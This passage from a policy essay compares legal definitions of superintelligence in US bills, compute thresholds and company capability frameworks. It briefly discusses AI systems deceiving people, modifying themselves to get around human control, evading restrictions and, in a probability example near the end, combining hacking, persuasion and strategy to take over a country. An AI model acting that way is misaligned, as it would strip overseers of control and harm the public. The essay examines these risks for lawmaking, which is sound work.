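A well-educated adult is a more demanding standard. On the test that Hendrycks and colleagues designed around this standard, GPT-5 got full marks in two of ten domains and nearly full marks in a third, which is far from "most domains". Two or three domains may not be "a broad range" either, but under the summary a broad range of *tasks* also counts. A lawyer could list hundreds of tasks that GPT-5 does at least as well as an educated adult, from translating a contract to solving a calculus problem, and the list would be longer for later models. If the standard is the best human expert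 in each field, probably no current system meets either version, because even the leading models have large gaps.

The summary also covers systems that people could easily modify to qualify. The software around a model can greatly change what it achieves, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, so without this clause a company could sell a model just below the limit and let customers add the software needed to reach it. But "easily" is vague too, because a change that takes a laboratory one afternoon may be impossible for most users.

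To show how the wordings differ, the table applies the 2025 statement's definition and the bill's tests to five of the example systems and to System B, which is far better than experts in six of ten domains.

| Example | 2025 statement | Summary's cognitive test | Press release's cognitive test | Disempowerment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated person | No | Yes | No | Only with many or very fast copies |
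| Planner without consciousness | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |
| All-but-cooking system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed superhuman system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System B | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Chess engine | No | No | No | No |

"Most domains" is better than "essentially all" at covering System B, but only barely, since it would miss a similar system with superhuman skill in five domains. "Match or exceed" would oddly make one emulated person with ordinary abilities a banned superintelligence. The planner shows why the bill also needs a disempowerment test, since a machine that is superhuman only at making and carrying out plans could fall outside all of the cognitive definitions.

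### Proving that a system could disempower humanity

The disempowerment test keeps "able" from Fox's criterion but drops "motivated". Leaving out motive makes sense for a law because nobody can yet reliably establish an AI's motives, and an AI able to overthrow governments would be alarming even if it seemed friendly.

This test is much harder to apply. As with Fox's criterion, the result depends on more than the AI, so the same model might meet the test when a company runs a million copies with internet access but fail it when run on one isolated computer.

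In an American criminal trial, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system could do something no system has ever done. Courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. The licensing part of the bill avoids some of these difficulties. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get the department's approval before public deployment. A regulator could put the burden of proof on the developer and refuse approval if the evidence was inconclusive. It would still have to choose an acceptable probability, and showing that an AI has less than a 1% chance of beating prepared defenders would take about 300 contests in which the defenders never lost.

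The summary refers to "undermining" the US government, while the press release mentions only overthrowing it. Undermining is a much lower standard. A persuasive chatbot that weakened trust in elections might undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity.

### Precursor characteristics

According to Roll Call, Casar also highlighted that the bill, in addition to these two tests, bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions.

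Taken literally, some of these conditions cover a lot of existing software. Even ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, deceived some interrogators in the Turing-test experiment. A law about deception would have to specify how serious the deception must be, how often it must succeed, and whether it counts if a user asked for it.

Whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover current models depends on its wording. In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar says the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which the article describes as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. No company has reported that its models do this. A ban on fully autonomous improvement would not cover models that write most of a company's code or lead part of its research, as Anthropic reports of Claude, but a ban on any system that can change its own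 functions might.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would ban AI already in use, based on the sponsors' account. The press release gives this claim some support, because Sanders and Casar write in it that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI.

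The sponsors might reply that this is the purpose of the bill, since Casar also wants to halt dangerous capabilities immediately. But he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. These aims can conflict, because a model that can help design a vaccine may also be able to help design a biological weapon. The law would need to distinguish between these uses, perhaps by assessing what the model does for users with the developer's safeguards in place. A regulator worried about theft would prefer to assess the model without safeguards, because a thief could remove them.

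### Compute thresholds

The pause on advanced AI uses a much simpler rule. The Standard reports that the House bill generally covers any system trained with at least $10^{25}$ computer operations, and that the head of the new department would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released.

A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. For an ordinary language model it is roughly

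$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its total is

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25},$$

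almost four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training text would need about $0.7 \times 10^{25}$ and would be exempt.

An inspector can also check the figure from outside, and no definition based on intelligence is as easy to check in advance. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second reach $10^{25}$ operations in about 29 days.

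The threshold measures the compute used to train a model, not what the model can do. Llama 3.1 is above it, and nobody considers that model a superintelligence. A specialised biology model could be well below it and still help someone make a pathogen. Training compute also excludes the computing power used to run the model afterwards, which determines how many copies can run and how long each can work on a problem.

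The annual adjustment is necessary because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed falls by roughly a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{25}$ operations to train today would take about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ in three years. To keep covering models of the same ability, the department would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, and each cut would bring more small companies and universities under the rules.

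The ban on fine-tuning could prevent developers from fixing safety problems. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that developers use to correct unsafe behaviour as well as to add abilities. Unless the law allowed safety fixes, a company that found a dangerous flaw in a released model might have to withdraw the model or leave the flaw in place.

### A definition for testing

An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), uses a narrower definition for a milder purpose. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced it in 2025. It would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI and require developers to comply with it before deployment. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty as at least $1 million for each day of violation.

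The programme would have to assess the chance of artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as a system that can operate autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and might be able to modify itself in ways that get around human control. Congress Docket describes the cognitive condition as "superhuman" performance instead of "match or exceed", so people who rely on summaries face the same ambiguity as with the Sanders bill.

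A system has to meet all three conditions in the Hawley bill, whereas either of the main tests is enough in the Sanders bill. The fixed superhuman system would therefore not count as a superintelligence under the Hawley bill, because it can't modify itself. This would be a serious gap in a ban, but it matters less in a testing programme that covers every system trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The government would test the fixed superhuman system anyway if its training used that much. However, a threshold of $10^{26}$ covers fewer systems than one of $10^{25}$, and Llama 3.1 falls between the two.

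A law that requires disclosure can be broader still. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If "little" turned out to cover a harmless system, its developer would have to file paperwork but would not face prison.

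The ban's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, may have a chance to reconsider their wording. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, but Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

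While Congress was considering a ban on superintelligence, President Donald Trump applied the term to all AI. On 29 September 2026 he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake".

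For now, the new term means the same as the old one, because the order adopts the existing statutory definition of AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* describes this as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans have set. The chess engine and the airport train both fit this description, so both count as Super Intelligence in federal documents.

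The order gives the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition. According to the full text in Hindustan Times, the proposal must assess whether the new definition should change or replace the statutory one, list any amendments to existing laws, and recommend further action by the president. Kratsios must submit the proposal to the president, but the order doesn't require him to publish it.

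The definition is also supposed to reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section, where AI systems "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity". An inspector would struggle to apply that description, because it arguably covers a spelling checker and might not cover a machine that could overthrow a government.

The renaming changes no existing law or regulation by itself, but it makes the debate harder to follow. Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and Sanders wants to ban it, but they mean different things by the word. Someone who learns the word from a government website could reasonably think that Sanders wants to ban weather forecasting software. Mondaq also warns of practical problems if federal terms no longer match those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules.

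### Naming the dangerous capabilities

Lawmakers could avoid the word "superintelligence" and regulate particular abilities instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends this for cyberattacks, virology and autonomous AI research. It also proposes that states deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Such a threat works only if both sides know what would trigger it, so a vague definition could start a conflict by accident.

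AI companies already use specific capabilities as thresholds in their safety frameworks, policies that commit them to stronger precautions as their models become more dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas of capability at two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well.

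| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits serious flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
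| AI research | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Improves itself through fully automated research |

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

Evaluators can test for abilities like these directly. For biology, they could give 50 novices an AI and another 50 only ordinary reference tools, and ask both groups to complete a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. If ten novices succeed with the AI and two without it, the AI has raised the success rate by 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 28. A regulator would still have to decide how much help is "meaningful", but a developer and a critic could debate that using the same result, without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

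The thresholds are also relevant to harm, unlike overall scores. They would cover Sotos's savants, which no definition of superintelligence covers, and exempt a system whose only superhuman ability was writing novels.

However, someone has to choose what goes on the list, and companies disagree about what belongs there. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. In later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI outperformed elite human debaters at persuasion, which makes leaving persuasion out look riskier. Companies can revise their frameworks at any time, but changing a list in a statute takes an act of Congress unless Congress lets a regulator update it.

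Separate thresholds can also miss a dangerous combination. Suppose that taking over a country requires success at hacking, persuasion, strategy and making money, and that a regulator flags any system with more than a 90% success rate at one of them. A system with 80% at all four stays below every threshold, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing the whole plan is

$$0.8^4 \approx 41\%.$$

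A system with a 95% success rate at hacking and 10% at each of the other abilities the plan requires would set off an alarm, although its chance of completing the plan is only about 0.1%. The Sanders bill's disempowerment test covers this gap in principle, because it applies to the whole plan. To apply it, evaluators would need long exercises that combine the abilities, such as a contest between an AI and a company's prepared defenders.

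Most capability lists would also miss gradual disempowerment, because an AI that can do an accountant's job cheaply isn't dangerous by itself. A broad cognitive test is more useful for that risk than thresholds for weapons and hacking.
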